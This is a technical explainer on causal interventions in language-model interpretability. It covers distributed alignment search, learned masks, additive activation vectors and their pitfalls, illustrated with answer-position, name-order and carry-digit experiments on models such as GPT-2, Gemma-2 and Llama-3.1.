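Suppose the base prompt labels its options A, B, C and D, and the right option is fourth. The counterfactual prompt labels them Q, R, S and T, and the right option is second. The researcher patches a component from the counterfactual run into the base run.

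If the component holds the position, the patch brings in "second", and the rest of the network finds the letter of the base prompt's second option and answers B. If the component holds the letter, the network answers R, even though R is not one of the base prompt's options. If it holds neither, the answer is still D.

Now suppose the counterfactual keeps the letters A to D and only moves the right option to second place. Patching a component that holds the position again makes the model answer B. Patching a component that holds the letter does the same, because the counterfactual's own answer is also B. Repeating the experiment with this pair therefore can't distinguish position from letter. Changing only the letters causes a different problem, because the position is then the same in both prompts and patching it has no effect.

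| Counterfactual letters | Right option | Answer if the component holds the position | Answer if it holds the letter | Answer if it holds neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D | second | B | B | D |
| Q R S T | fourth | D | T | D |
| Q R S T | second | B | R | D |

A pair of inputs is informative only if the rival hypotheses predict different outputs for it, so its usefulness depends on which hypotheses a researcher is comparing. In the example with triangles and squares, copying the comparison for either the first or the second pair of shapes gives "true", so a researcher could not use that experiment to determine which of the two comparisons a group of neurons holds.

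Mueller and colleagues averaged the scores over all three kinds of counterfactual in the table. The paper gives no chance levels, but they follow from the table. A component that holds neither variable matches the prediction for position on the pairs that change only the letters, so it scores about 33% for position. It scores 0% for letter. A component that holds only the letter also scores 33% for position, because it matches the prediction on the pairs that change only the position. A position score in the forties is therefore weak evidence that a component holds the position.

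### Distributed alignment search

The same vector may contain both the position and the letter, in which case copying the whole vector changes both. Each variable also might not have its own set of neurons. When researchers trained a network on the task with pairs of shapes instead of setting its weights by hand, they could not find groups of neurons that matched the two comparisons, but they did find a match after rotating the coordinate axes of a layer's activity.

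Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. To look for the position at one layer and token, it proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a number k and start with k random directions of length one, all perpendicular to one another.
2. Take a pair of prompts and run the interchange intervention on the causal model to get the target answer. For the pair with new letters and a new position, the target is B.
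3. Run the network on both prompts and record the vectors h_b (base) and h_c (counterfactual) at the chosen place.
4. Replace only what lies along the k directions. If R is the matrix with these directions as its columns, the new vector is h_new = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_c − h_b).
5. Let the base run continue from h_new and compute a loss that is small when the network gives the target answer a high probability.
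6. Adjust the directions to reduce the loss, keeping them perpendicular and leaving the network's own parameters alone. Repeat over many pairs, and then measure IIA on new questions.

As a two-dimensional example, let h_b = (1, 2) and h_c = (6, 2), and let the single learned direction be (0.6, 0.8). The base vector's component along this direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the counterfactual vector's is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.2. The replacement adds the difference of 3 to the base vector along the learned direction, so h_new = (1, 2) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 4.4). The new vector has the counterfactual vector's component of 5.2 along the learned direction and keeps the base vector's component of 0.4 along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6).

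Mueller and colleagues set k to 16 for the position. For the letter, they let DAS use half the dimensions of the residual stream, reasoning that token embeddings occupy a larger space. DAS could therefore search far more dimensions for the letter, so the two variables' scores are hard to compare directly.

### Learned masks

A mask is a more restricted tool than DAS, because it starts from a fixed list of features and learns only which of them to replace. Each feature gets a weight m between 0 and 1, and its patched value is

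(1 − m) × base value + m × counterfactual value

Training adjusts the mask's weights to make the network give the causal model's answers, as in DAS. A temperature setting falls from 1 to 0.01 during training, which pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, so the final mask either keeps or replaces each feature.

Mueller and colleagues tried masks on three lists of features. The simplest was the vector's own dimensions. The second was its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. The third was the features of published sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. In the two-dimensional example, a mask on the vector's own dimensions could change the first number from 1 to 6 but could not produce (2.8, 4.4), because both vectors have 2 as their second number.

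DAS and the masks both learn from the causal model's answers, so a good fit on the training pairs would mean little by itself, especially with only about 300 pairs.

### Results for three models

At each layer, Mueller and colleagues tested the residual stream at the final token and at the token of the correct letter in the list, and kept the better score. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

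| Method | Gemma-2: letter | Gemma-2: position | Llama-3.1: letter | Llama-3.1: position | Qwen-2.5: letter | Qwen-2.5: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 86 (95) | 78 (100) |
| Mask on own dimensions | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 46 (94) | 60 (99) |
| Mask on principal components | 57 (96) | 52 (81) | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 22 (76) | 54 (100) |
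| Mask on autoencoder features | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | – | – |
| Whole vector | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 35 (99) | 49 (99) |

With DAS, the best layer for position scores at least 91% in all three models. A component that holds only the letter could only score about 33%. A score as high as 91% requires the network to answer B on many pairs where the base answer is D and the counterfactual answer is R. This is good evidence that all three models hold the position at some stage and use it to look up the letter.

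The masks did worse on average. The autoencoder features were no better than the vector's own dimensions for either variable, even though autoencoders are meant to find more meaningful units. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the principal components performed poorly because there were few examples.

The numbers are also less precise than they look, because each test set had only 50 questions and the benchmark drops any question that the network answers wrongly on the base prompt or on a counterfactual. Random letters made the task much harder for two of the models. Accuracy with these letters was 90% for Llama-3.1, 70% for Gemma-2 and 52% for Qwen-2.5. At most 26 of the 50 questions should therefore remain for Qwen-2.5, so a single question changes its score on each kind of pair by about four percentage points.

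A larger set of school science questions, such as how a tiger gets its stripes, gave similar results. Its test set has 1,188 questions, and the prompt doesn't contain the fact needed to answer them. DAS scored 88 (94) for letter and 76 (88) for position in Gemma-2, and 88 (99) and 74 (84) in Llama-3.1. So the two-step causal model also fits questions that require knowledge. But Mueller and colleagues trained new directions for this dataset, so the scores don't establish that the same directions carry the position in both datasets.

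Later attempts to improve on DAS gained little on the color questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two extensions that add non-linear functions during training. The better one raised the average for position from 77 to 81 in Llama-3.1 and from 78 to 81 in Qwen-2.5, but a few test questions could account for these gains.

### Why whole-vector patching works only at some layers

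Copying the whole vector scores 100% for letter at the best layer of Gemma-2, but only 61% on average. The perfect score is guaranteed because the vector at the final token in the last layer determines the next token, so copying it from the counterfactual run always produces the counterfactual's answer. This would be true in any network, whether or not it had used a position.

In the earliest layers, the final token's vector does not yet contain anything about the answer, so patching it has no effect and the score for position should be about 33%. In the last layers the vector contains the letter, and the score should again be about 33%. Whole-vector patching can reveal the position only in the layers between, after the position has arrived and before the network has looked up the letter. This would explain why the averages for position are as low as 44 to 49%.

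At least one layer in Qwen-2.5 fits this description almost perfectly, since copying the whole vector there scores 99% for position. The best layers in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 reach only 77% and 68%, and DAS raises these scores to 93% and 91%. In these two models, the vector apparently always contains something else that interferes when one copies all of it. Mueller and colleagues attribute the failures of whole-vector patching to a mixture of position, letter and information about where the token is in the text.

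With DAS, the answer letter is separable at nearly every layer of Gemma-2. In early layers, the high scores most likely come from the token of the correct letter in the list of options, rather than from an answer the network has already retrieved. The vector at that token begins as the embedding of "D". Replacing its letter content with that of "R" in effect relabels the fourth option, and the right answer to the relabeled question is R. The causal model also predicts R when the retrieved letter is replaced. These pairs therefore cannot distinguish an option's label from the answer the network has retrieved, and the 95% average for letter combines the two.

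### Predicted answers and fitted effects

A causal model predicts which answer will appear after a patch, while a factorial fit predicts how far a score will move. The base prompt and the three kinds of counterfactual cross two factors, position and letters, so one can compare the two approaches on the same prompts. As an invented example, suppose the score is the logit of D minus the logit of B, and that it is 3 when the patched network answers D, −3 when it answers B, and 0 when it answers with another letter.

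| Prompt that supplies the patch | Component that holds the position | Component that holds the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Both original | 3 | 3 |
| New letters | 3 | 0 |
| New position | −3 | −3 |
| New letters and new position | −3 | 0 |

For the component that holds the position, the two-factor formula gives a coefficient of 3 for position and 0 for everything else. For the component that holds the letter, it gives 1.5 for position, 0 for letters and 1.5 for their interaction. A researcher who looked only at main effects would conclude that this second component carries the position and has nothing to do with letters. The causal model describes it with a single variable, the answer letter, which depends on both the labels and the position of the right option.

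IIA has the opposite weakness, since it does not capture effects too small to change the answer. Inverting only the name in Wang and colleagues' four heads lowered the logit difference but, on average, did not reverse it. A causal model in which the name alone determined the answer would have scored poorly, and researchers might have missed the name signal that the factorial fit picked up. For that task, Mueller and colleagues combined the approaches by using their fitted formula as the last mechanism of a causal model. The model then outputs a logit difference, and they scored the match by squared error instead of IIA.

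### What a match explains

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect these experiments to the view that explaining an outcome means identifying what makes a difference to it. A match between the network and a causal model provides this, because someone who has found the directions for position can make the network name the second option without changing the prompt, and can say what it would have answered if the internal position had been different.

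According to the same paper, a part of a system represents something only if it carries the relevant information, the system uses that information, and the part can be wrong. Patching tests whether the network uses the information, and it also deliberately creates an error. The network's activity then indicates the second option while pink is still fourth, and the network answers B.

How much a match explains depends on which transformations the search allows. If they can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm can match almost any network that solves the task, so DAS scores are meaningful partly because DAS allows only rotations.

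A match on one set of prompts can also fail on others. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who can judge whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation. If the child uses a general procedure for comparing pairs and can tell up from down, it should also succeed with arrows. Failure would mean the child had learned only something narrower about shapes and faces. An equivalent test for a language model would learn the directions for position on questions with four options and apply them to longer lists. Mueller and colleagues made versions of the color questions with two to ten options, but published scores only for the four-option questions.

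## Separate directions for name and position inside the same heads

The name and position signals from the four S-inhibition heads have nearly additive effects on GPT-2 small's logit difference. But Wang and colleagues replaced all four heads' outputs at once, so their fit does not show whether the signals are in different heads or in separate directions within each head. The heads might also mix the signals so thoroughly that no patch could change one without changing the other, even though the later layers still produce an additive score.

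### Moving one signal at a time

Mueller and colleagues tested this by turning their fitted formula into a causal model with two variables, the subject's position and the subject's name. The output mechanism compares each variable with the base prompt's text and puts +1 into the formula for a match and −1 for a mismatch. They then looked for parts of the four heads' outputs that act like each variable.

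The counterfactuals were the swap, the replacement, and both edits together. The table gives the logit difference the formula predicts when a patch transfers only position information, only name information, or both.

| Edits in the counterfactual | Levels that differ from the base | Patch moves position | Patch moves name | Patch moves both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | position | −1.19 | 2.82 | −1.19 |
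| Replacement | position and name | −1.19 | 1.29 | −2.73 |
| Swap and replacement | name | 2.82 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

The score is the mean squared error of the predicted logit difference, so lower is better. A good patch for position must leave the score at 2.82 when only the name differs, and a good patch for the name must leave it at 2.82 when only the position differs.

| Method | Error for position | Error for name |
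|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Mask on own dimensions | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Mask on principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |

They tried every subset of the four whole heads except the empty set and the full set. They assigned the position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the name to head 8.10. DAS learned 32 directions for each variable.

The square roots of these errors are between 1.4 and 1.7 logits. The coefficients are about 2.0 for position and 0.8 for name, so inverting the position moves the score by 4.0 logits and inverting the name moves it by 1.5. On a single sentence, the typical error for the name is therefore about as large as the effect of inverting it.

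The error may come mainly from variation between sentences rather than from poor separation. The causal model predicts the same score for every sentence in a set, while real scores vary with the names and the wording. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the unpatched scores averaged 3.56 and about 0.7% fell below zero. If they follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.45, which gives a squared error of about 2.1 even without patching.

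If the three sets are weighted equally, the predictions above imply that a bad patch would produce the errors below. The benchmark does not include these values, and variation between sentences would add to them.

| What the patch really moves | Error for position | Error for name |
|---|---|---|
| Only the intended signal | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Both signals | 1.6 | 10.7 |
| Only the other signal | 8.2 | 8.2 |

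An error of 2.08 for the name rules out a patch that also moves the whole position signal. It is less informative about whether the patch moves the name, because doing nothing would add only 1.6 to the error. An error of 2.20 for position shows that the patch moves the position, but it could also move part of the name signal. If the benchmark's sentences scatter about as much as Wang and colleagues' do, the DAS errors are close to the lowest possible. Without a figure for that scatter, the errors don't show how complete the separation is.

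Whole heads do not fully separate the name from the position. Patching head 8.10 alone gives an error of 7.28 for position. If this head carried only the name, the error would be at least 8.2, so it must carry some of the position too. Head 7.9, which the search assigned to position, has a slightly lower error for the name (2.80) than head 8.10 does (2.82). DAS improves on whole heads by 0.25 for position and 0.74 for the name, which suggests that directions within the heads separate the two signals better than whole heads do.

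### An activation as a sum of vectors

DAS learns its directions from the model's answers. One can also look for the two signals in the activations themselves, by writing a head's output on a prompt as

h ≈ m + u(position) + u(name)

Here m is the head's average output over the dataset. Each level of each factor has its own vector u, so there is one for "first", one for "second" and one for each name. To edit a factor, a researcher subtracts the vector for its current level and adds the vector for the new one.

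The simplest way to estimate a level's vector is to average the activations over all prompts with that level and subtract m. The alternative is least-squares regression, which fits all the vectors together. As an invented example, let a head's output consist of two numbers:

| | Name John | Name Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Second place | (5, 3) | (5, 1) |
| First place | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |

With the same number of prompts in each cell, m is (3, 2). The average for "John" is (3, 3), so John's vector is (0, 1) and Mary's is (0, −1). The vector for second place is (2, 0), and the vector for first place is (−2, 0). Regression gives the same result, and the four vectors together with m reproduce every cell exactly.

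Now suppose the factors are partly confounded, with 40 prompts in the top left and bottom right cells and 10 in each of the other two. The overall mean is still (3, 2), but John's average becomes (4.2, 3) because most of the Johns are now in second place. Averaging gives John the vector (1.2, 1), and replacing it with Mary's would also move the first number 60% of the way to its value for the other position. Regression still finds (0, 1). If John were always in second place and Mary always in first, regression would fail too, because infinitely many sets of vectors would fit equally well.

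An interaction inside the activation appears as a part that no sum of separate vectors can reproduce. With two levels per factor, its formula is the one for the coefficient c, with activations in place of logit differences:

c = [h(second, John) − h(second, Mary) − h(first, John) + h(first, Mary)] / 4

In the table above, c is (0, 0). If the bottom right cell were (1, 5) instead of (1, 1), c would be (0, 1), and the averages for John and Mary would be identical. Both name vectors would then be zero, even though changing the name would still change the head's output in either position. Replacing the position vector for Mary in second place would wrongly give (1, 3), which is the head's output for John in first place. A researcher can allow for interactions by fitting a separate vector for each combination of name and position and checking whether these vectors fit better.

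### Vectors for names and positions in GPT-2

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) applied this additive account to GPT-2 small. Their factors were the subject's name, the indirect object's name, and which name came first. They used 20,000 prompts to estimate vectors for these factors in the outputs and internal activations of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Plain averaging worked well because names and positions varied independently in these prompts. They tested the vectors on new names and a new sentence template.

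For each edit, they compared the edited model's next word with the patched model's, where the patch came from a real prompt with the desired levels. The two agreed more than 80% of the time in every group of heads they tested. For the subject's name, however, even the unedited model agreed with the patched one in most cases, as expected, because the name signal is usually too weak to change the answer by itself. Agreement on the next word is therefore good evidence for the position vectors but weak evidence for the subject-name vectors.

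Using a separate vector for each name in each position could have captured an interaction between name and position, but the reconstructed activations were nearly the same as before. Each of these vectors was in effect a name vector plus half of the position vector. This is the most direct evidence that name and position combine additively inside the activations as well as in the output. The result depends on the choice of factors, since describing each prompt by its first, second and third name gave a poor approximation.

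The vectors can also show how a later head uses the signals. A head's attention to a token depends on the dot product of a query and a key. If both are sums of vectors, the dot product is a sum of terms, one for each pair of vectors. In name mover 10.0, nearly all of these terms were close to zero. The exceptions paired the subject's name, the position, or the indirect object's name with itself. The two name terms each reduced attention to the matching name, so this head relied on position to choose between them. The position and subject vectors in its query came from the S-inhibition heads, while the indirect object vector came from the two name movers in layer 9.

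Makelov and colleagues mainly wanted a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which find features without labels. Autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences allowed some control over position, but required changes to more features than the labeled vectors did. Those trained on general web text often needed changes to 32 features or more. An autoencoder can also miss a signal that the network uses. In the query of head 10.0, the autoencoders found features for many indirect objects but for few subjects, although deleting either signal changed the logit difference by about 0.5. The subjects' vectors were slightly shorter, and when the researchers shrank the indirect objects' vectors, more features for subjects appeared.

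These results date from 2024. The 2025 benchmark tests the S-inhibition heads more directly, because it measures how far each edit moves the score rather than only whether the next word changes.

### Patches that work through an inactive pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already raised an objection to learned directions such as those of DAS. Patching along such a direction can change the output as intended even if the network never uses that direction to carry the signal.

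Their smallest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second unit is connected to the output but dormant, since it is zero for every input.

Let the base input be 1 and the counterfactual input 5, so the hidden activities are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Now patch along the direction v = (0.707, 0.707, 0), which combines the first two units. The base activity's component along v is 0.707 and the counterfactual's is 3.536. Adding the difference of 2.828 along v gives

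(1, 0, 1) + 2.828 × (0.707, 0.707, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit would have given the same answer, yet the third unit has not changed. The patch used the variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one. Copying the first two units completely gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. One direction within a pair of units thus has an effect that the pair as a whole does not have.

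The same thing happens in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for position in the feed-forward block of layer 8, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this block. The block's output matrix maps at least 2,304 of its 3,072 hidden dimensions to zero, so they are disconnected from the output. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues also used DAS on the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names.

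| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Share of answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, all hidden activity | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward block, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, only the part the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

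Copying the whole block slightly helps the model, but copying one direction within it removes nearly half of the logit difference. Most of this effect disappears without the disconnected part. After the block's weights were replaced with random ones, there was still a direction with an even stronger effect.

The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks. Its effect survives removing everything the name movers cannot read. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. So a single direction carries the position signal between the two groups of heads.

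The small example is weak because its labels depend on the choice of axes. The hidden activity along v is x/√2 and the output's weight along v is √2, so v alone contributes the full x to the output. The other two axes can then be (1, −1, 2)/√6, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and (−1, 1, 1)/√3, which affects the output but is always zero. The third unit is now a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one, so by the same reasoning it would be the illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, but they answer that a similar change of axes in GPT-2 would have to mix the feed-forward block's activity with the residual stream, which are different components. In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition.

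The practical check is to compare a direction's effect with that of the whole component, and the dispute over the word "illusion" doesn't affect it. The S-inhibition heads do well on it, since copying their whole outputs reverses the model's answer. A head's output has only 64 dimensions and enters a stream of 768, so its output matrix need not erase any of the 64. Both facts make the DAS results for these heads more credible than those for the feed-forward block. But later layers may ignore some directions in the heads' outputs, and the 32 directions for each variable could include dormant ones.

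### Mappings that fit almost any causal model

DAS is at least limited to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this limit, when the search may use any reversible function of a layer's activity. They proved that some such function then makes a network match any given algorithm for the task perfectly. The proof requires that

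- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activation that produces each possible answer;
- the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces a unique activation, a flexible enough function can recover the input from the activation and compute any variable from that input. After the intervention, the function can output an activation that produces the required answer. The function then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

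The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, and the one in the proof amounts to extreme overfitting. Such a mapping might not be learnable from limited data or work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained mappings on the Mary-and-John task, with a causal model whose only internal variable is whether the subject came first or second. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and measured interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples.

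A non-linear mapping with eight layers reached nearly 100% accuracy throughout the training of the largest model, even at the start, when the model's parameters were random. The model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The mapping also reached 100% on the untrained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained largest model, and their accuracy rose along with the model's.

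A flexible mapping can score highly even on a network that can't do the task, so a high score is hardly evidence that the network has a position variable. It is much harder to get a high score from such a network with a rotation, but searching only over rotations can miss variables that a network stores in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a mapping should be, a problem that earlier research on probes also left unsolved.

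This matters for the non-linear extensions of DAS that Arad and colleagues report. In Llama-3.1, these extensions raised average accuracy on facts about cities by 8 to 12 percentage points, a larger gain than on multiple-choice questions. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may find features that are not in the model, and call for further checks. On the Mary-and-John task, teams submitted only circuits, not directions for name or position, so the shared task adds no new errors for the four heads.

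### Patched activations unlike natural ones

In the small network, no input could produce the patched activity (3, 2, 1), because the second unit is always zero and the other two are always equal. Makelov and colleagues observed something similar in GPT-2. The output of the feed-forward block in layer 8 normally differs only weakly between the two name orders along the direction that guides the name movers. After the patch, the difference was strong and had the opposite sign.

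*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant and colleagues, 2026) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless changes, which lie in directions that don't affect the network's behavior, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that are normally inactive. To reduce pernicious changes, they add a term to the training loss that keeps patched activations close to natural ones.

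This problem can also occur with additive vectors. When Makelov and colleagues edited a factor in several layers one after another, the first edit had already changed the input of the later heads, and repeating it there could push the activations outside their normal range. They saw this in the name movers of layers 9 and 10, so they computed all the edited activations in advance and inserted them together.

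A crossed dataset contains a real prompt for every combination of levels, so a researcher can check the effect of a patch directly. After moving only the position signal, the researcher can compare a head's patched output with its output on the prompt that has the new position and the old name. If position and name are additive inside the activation, the two outputs should be close. A large difference would mean either that the factors interact there or that the patch changed something else.

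## The carry digit in two-digit addition

A researcher can edit a subject's name and position directly because both are visible in the text, but other variables in a causal model don't appear in the prompt. One example is the carry digit in addition. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so a 1 is carried into the tens column. A researcher can change that carry only by changing the ones digits, which usually changes other things too. Mueller and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 represent a carry when they add two-digit numbers, and every method in their benchmark did poorly.

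### The carry as an interaction

The causal model splits each number into a tens digit and a ones digit and computes three variables:

- Carry = 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise
- Ones digit of the answer = the last digit of the sum of the ones digits
- Remaining digits of the answer = the sum of the tens digits + Carry

For 17 + 25, the carry is 1, the ones digit is 2 and the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The benchmark's main text sets the carry to 1 only if the ones digits sum to more than 10, which would make 15 + 25 equal 30. Its appendix has the correct condition, a sum of more than 9.

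The carry depends on both ones digits together:

| | Second ones digit is 5 | Second ones digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First ones digit is 7 | 7 + 5 = 12, carry 1 | 7 + 1 = 8, carry 0 |
| First ones digit is 1 | 1 + 5 = 6, carry 0 | 1 + 1 = 2, carry 0 |

Changing the 7 to a 1 removes the carry if the other digit is 5, but has no effect if the other digit is 1. If we treat the carry as Y in the two-factor formula and code the larger digits as +1, all four coefficients equal 0.25, so the interaction is as large as the coefficient for either digit.

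Other digits can give quite different results. If the first ones digit is 7 or 1 and the second is 9 or 2, there is a carry whenever the second is 9 and never when it is 2, so the interaction is zero. Over all 100 pairs of ones digits, each digit alone accounts for exactly a third of the carry's variance, and the interaction accounts for the remaining third. The carry is never a pure exclusive-or of the two digits, because raising a digit can't remove a carry.

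If a component passes on only the carry, the interaction disappears once the researcher uses the carry itself as the factor, as it did for the order of the two names. But the researcher then needs prompt pairs that separate a change in the carry from its consequences.

### A prediction that matches the counterfactual's own answer

Half of the benchmark's pairs target the carry. In one of them, the base prompt is 17 + 75 = 92 and the counterfactual is 11 + 71 = 82. The tens digits are the same and both answers end in 2, so the pair appears to isolate the carry. Moving the carry from the counterfactual into the base changes the predicted answer from 92 to 82.

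But 82 is also the counterfactual's own answer. Activity that holds the whole answer, or only its tens digit, would pass the test just as well. The benchmark's illustration of an interchange intervention uses a better pair, 17 + 25 = 42 and 30 + 47 = 77:

| What the patched activity holds | 17 + 75, patched from 11 + 71 | 17 + 25, patched from 30 + 47 |
|---|---|---|
| The carry | 82 | 32 |
| The sum of the ones digits | 82 | 37 |
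| The tens digit of the answer | 82 | 72 |
| The whole answer | 82 | 77 |
| None of these | 92 | 42 |

The first pair can show that the patched activity affects the answer, but not which of the four quantities it holds. The second pair can distinguish between them because the predicted answer is different for each quantity.

This confound is unavoidable when the carry is the only variable that differs. The causal model computes the answer from the tens digits, the carry and the answer's ones digit. If two of these are already the same in both problems, replacing the third with its counterfactual value must produce the counterfactual's answer. Another pair in the benchmark, 27 + 64 = 91 and 21 + 60 = 81, has the same problem. Changing one variable at a time separates that variable from the ones held fixed, but not from whatever the network computes from it.

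Crossing the carry with the tens digits of the two numbers would solve this. Here is an invented set for the base prompt 17 + 75, in which every answer ends in 2:

| Counterfactual | Carry | Tens digits | Prediction if the patch moves the carry | Prediction if it moves the answer's tens digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 75 = 92 | same | same | 92 | 92 |
| 11 + 71 = 82 | changed | same | 82 | 82 |
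| 27 + 35 = 62 | same | changed | 92 | 62 |
| 21 + 31 = 52 | changed | changed | 82 | 52 |

The two rows with changed tens digits distinguish the hypotheses. The four prompts can't distinguish the carry from the sum of the ones digits. That would require counterfactuals whose answers end in a different digit. Mueller and colleagues didn't use a crossed set, but the other half of their pairs are randomly chosen sums, which usually differ in all these respects.

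The benchmark's main text and appendix give contradictory descriptions of the targeted pairs. According to the main text, they leave the carry unchanged. According to the appendix, they add a carry where the base has none and remove it where the base has one. The arithmetic fits the appendix's description, since 7 + 5 produces a carry and 1 + 1 does not. If the carry were unchanged, moving it could never alter the answer.

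### Results for Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2

Llama-3.1 answered 96% of the addition prompts correctly and Gemma-2 answered 65%. Mueller and colleagues kept only the correctly answered prompts and patched the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. DAS could use 16 directions.

DAS and whole-vector patching both seemed to find the carry at the last token in Llama's middle layers on the targeted pairs, but failed on the random pairs. Mueller and colleagues concluded that the activity in those layers probably represents the tens digit of the answer.

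The overall scores average both kinds of pairs. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Method | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Mask on own dimensions | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Mask on principal components | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| Mask on autoencoder features | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Whole vector | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

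A patch with no effect scores about 25%, because it fails on every targeted pair but is right on the half of the random pairs where both prompts have the same carry. A patch that moves the whole answer, the answer's tens digit or the sum of the ones digits scores roughly 50 to 55%, because it succeeds on every targeted pair and on at most about a tenth of the random ones.

Gemma's 31% with DAS is thus not much better than doing nothing, and Llama's 54% is what we would expect from moving the wrong variable. Even the 65% in Llama's best layer is weak evidence for a carry. A patch that changed the answer on all targeted pairs and had no effect on any random pair would score 75%. These reference values are only approximate. Copying the whole vector in the last layer should score about 50% in Llama, but the published maximum is 45%.

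Mueller and colleagues think Llama did better because it reads a number such as 17 as one token, while Gemma reads and writes each digit separately.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, define the target differently. For each sum, they list the answers with and without a carry, such as 42 and 32 for 17 + 25. They then train a set of directions so that a patch shifts the model's probability between these two answers to match the counterfactual's carry. Their training loss for arithmetic also penalizes any probability on answers outside this list, so a patch that makes the model answer 72 or 77 counts as a failure. But even this stricter target needs varied pairs, because in a pair like 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, the first sum's answer without a carry is 82, which is also the counterfactual's own answer.

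### Networks in which patching does move a carry

Two experiments on small, specially trained networks suggest that the poor scores are not due to patching and DAS being bad at finding carries.

*PLOT* (2026) tests DAS on a recurrent network that adds four-bit binary numbers column by column. The causal model has three carries, each passed from one column to the next. DAS found directions for them with an average accuracy of 99.1% on test pairs, which included changes to the numbers and counterfactuals aimed at the carries.

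A transformer trained on multiplication provides a closer comparison. In long multiplication, each column adds up several digit products and the carry from the previous column, and carries in this dataset reached 30. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports patches meant to change the carry into one column from 5 to 10. When the patched-in activity came from an individually matched example, the output digit changed as predicted in 85 to 95% of cases. When it was an average over unmatched examples with the desired carry, the success rate fell to about 10%, no better than picking a digit at random.

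The unmatched average mixed the carry with variation in the column's own sum. In this network, that confounding hid a carry that patching could move. In Llama, it made a different variable look like the carry. Prompt pairs therefore need to be checked as carefully when a patch fails as when it succeeds.

### Why language models might lack a movable carry

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form that DAS and the masks can't isolate. For example, a model could store a value in the length of a vector rather than its direction.

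There is some evidence that the carry's representation depends on the digit being computed. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that activations during the addition of several numbers cluster by answer digit, and that within each cluster they separate further by incoming carry. If the direction of this separation differed between clusters, the carry and the answer digit would interact inside the activation, and no single replacement along fixed directions would work for all digits. The clusters alone don't show whether the direction differs or whether the model uses the separation.

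In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to change carries in Olmo-3-7B while the model wrote out its reasoning about longer sums. Dalton chose pairs of prompts with opposite carries into one column, so that switching the carry should change only that column's digit. A patch counted as successful only if the complete answer was right. DAS succeeded on 1.6% of 64 held-out pairs for an early version of the model and on 12.5% for the final version. Copying all the activity at eight tokens in layer 27 never succeeded.

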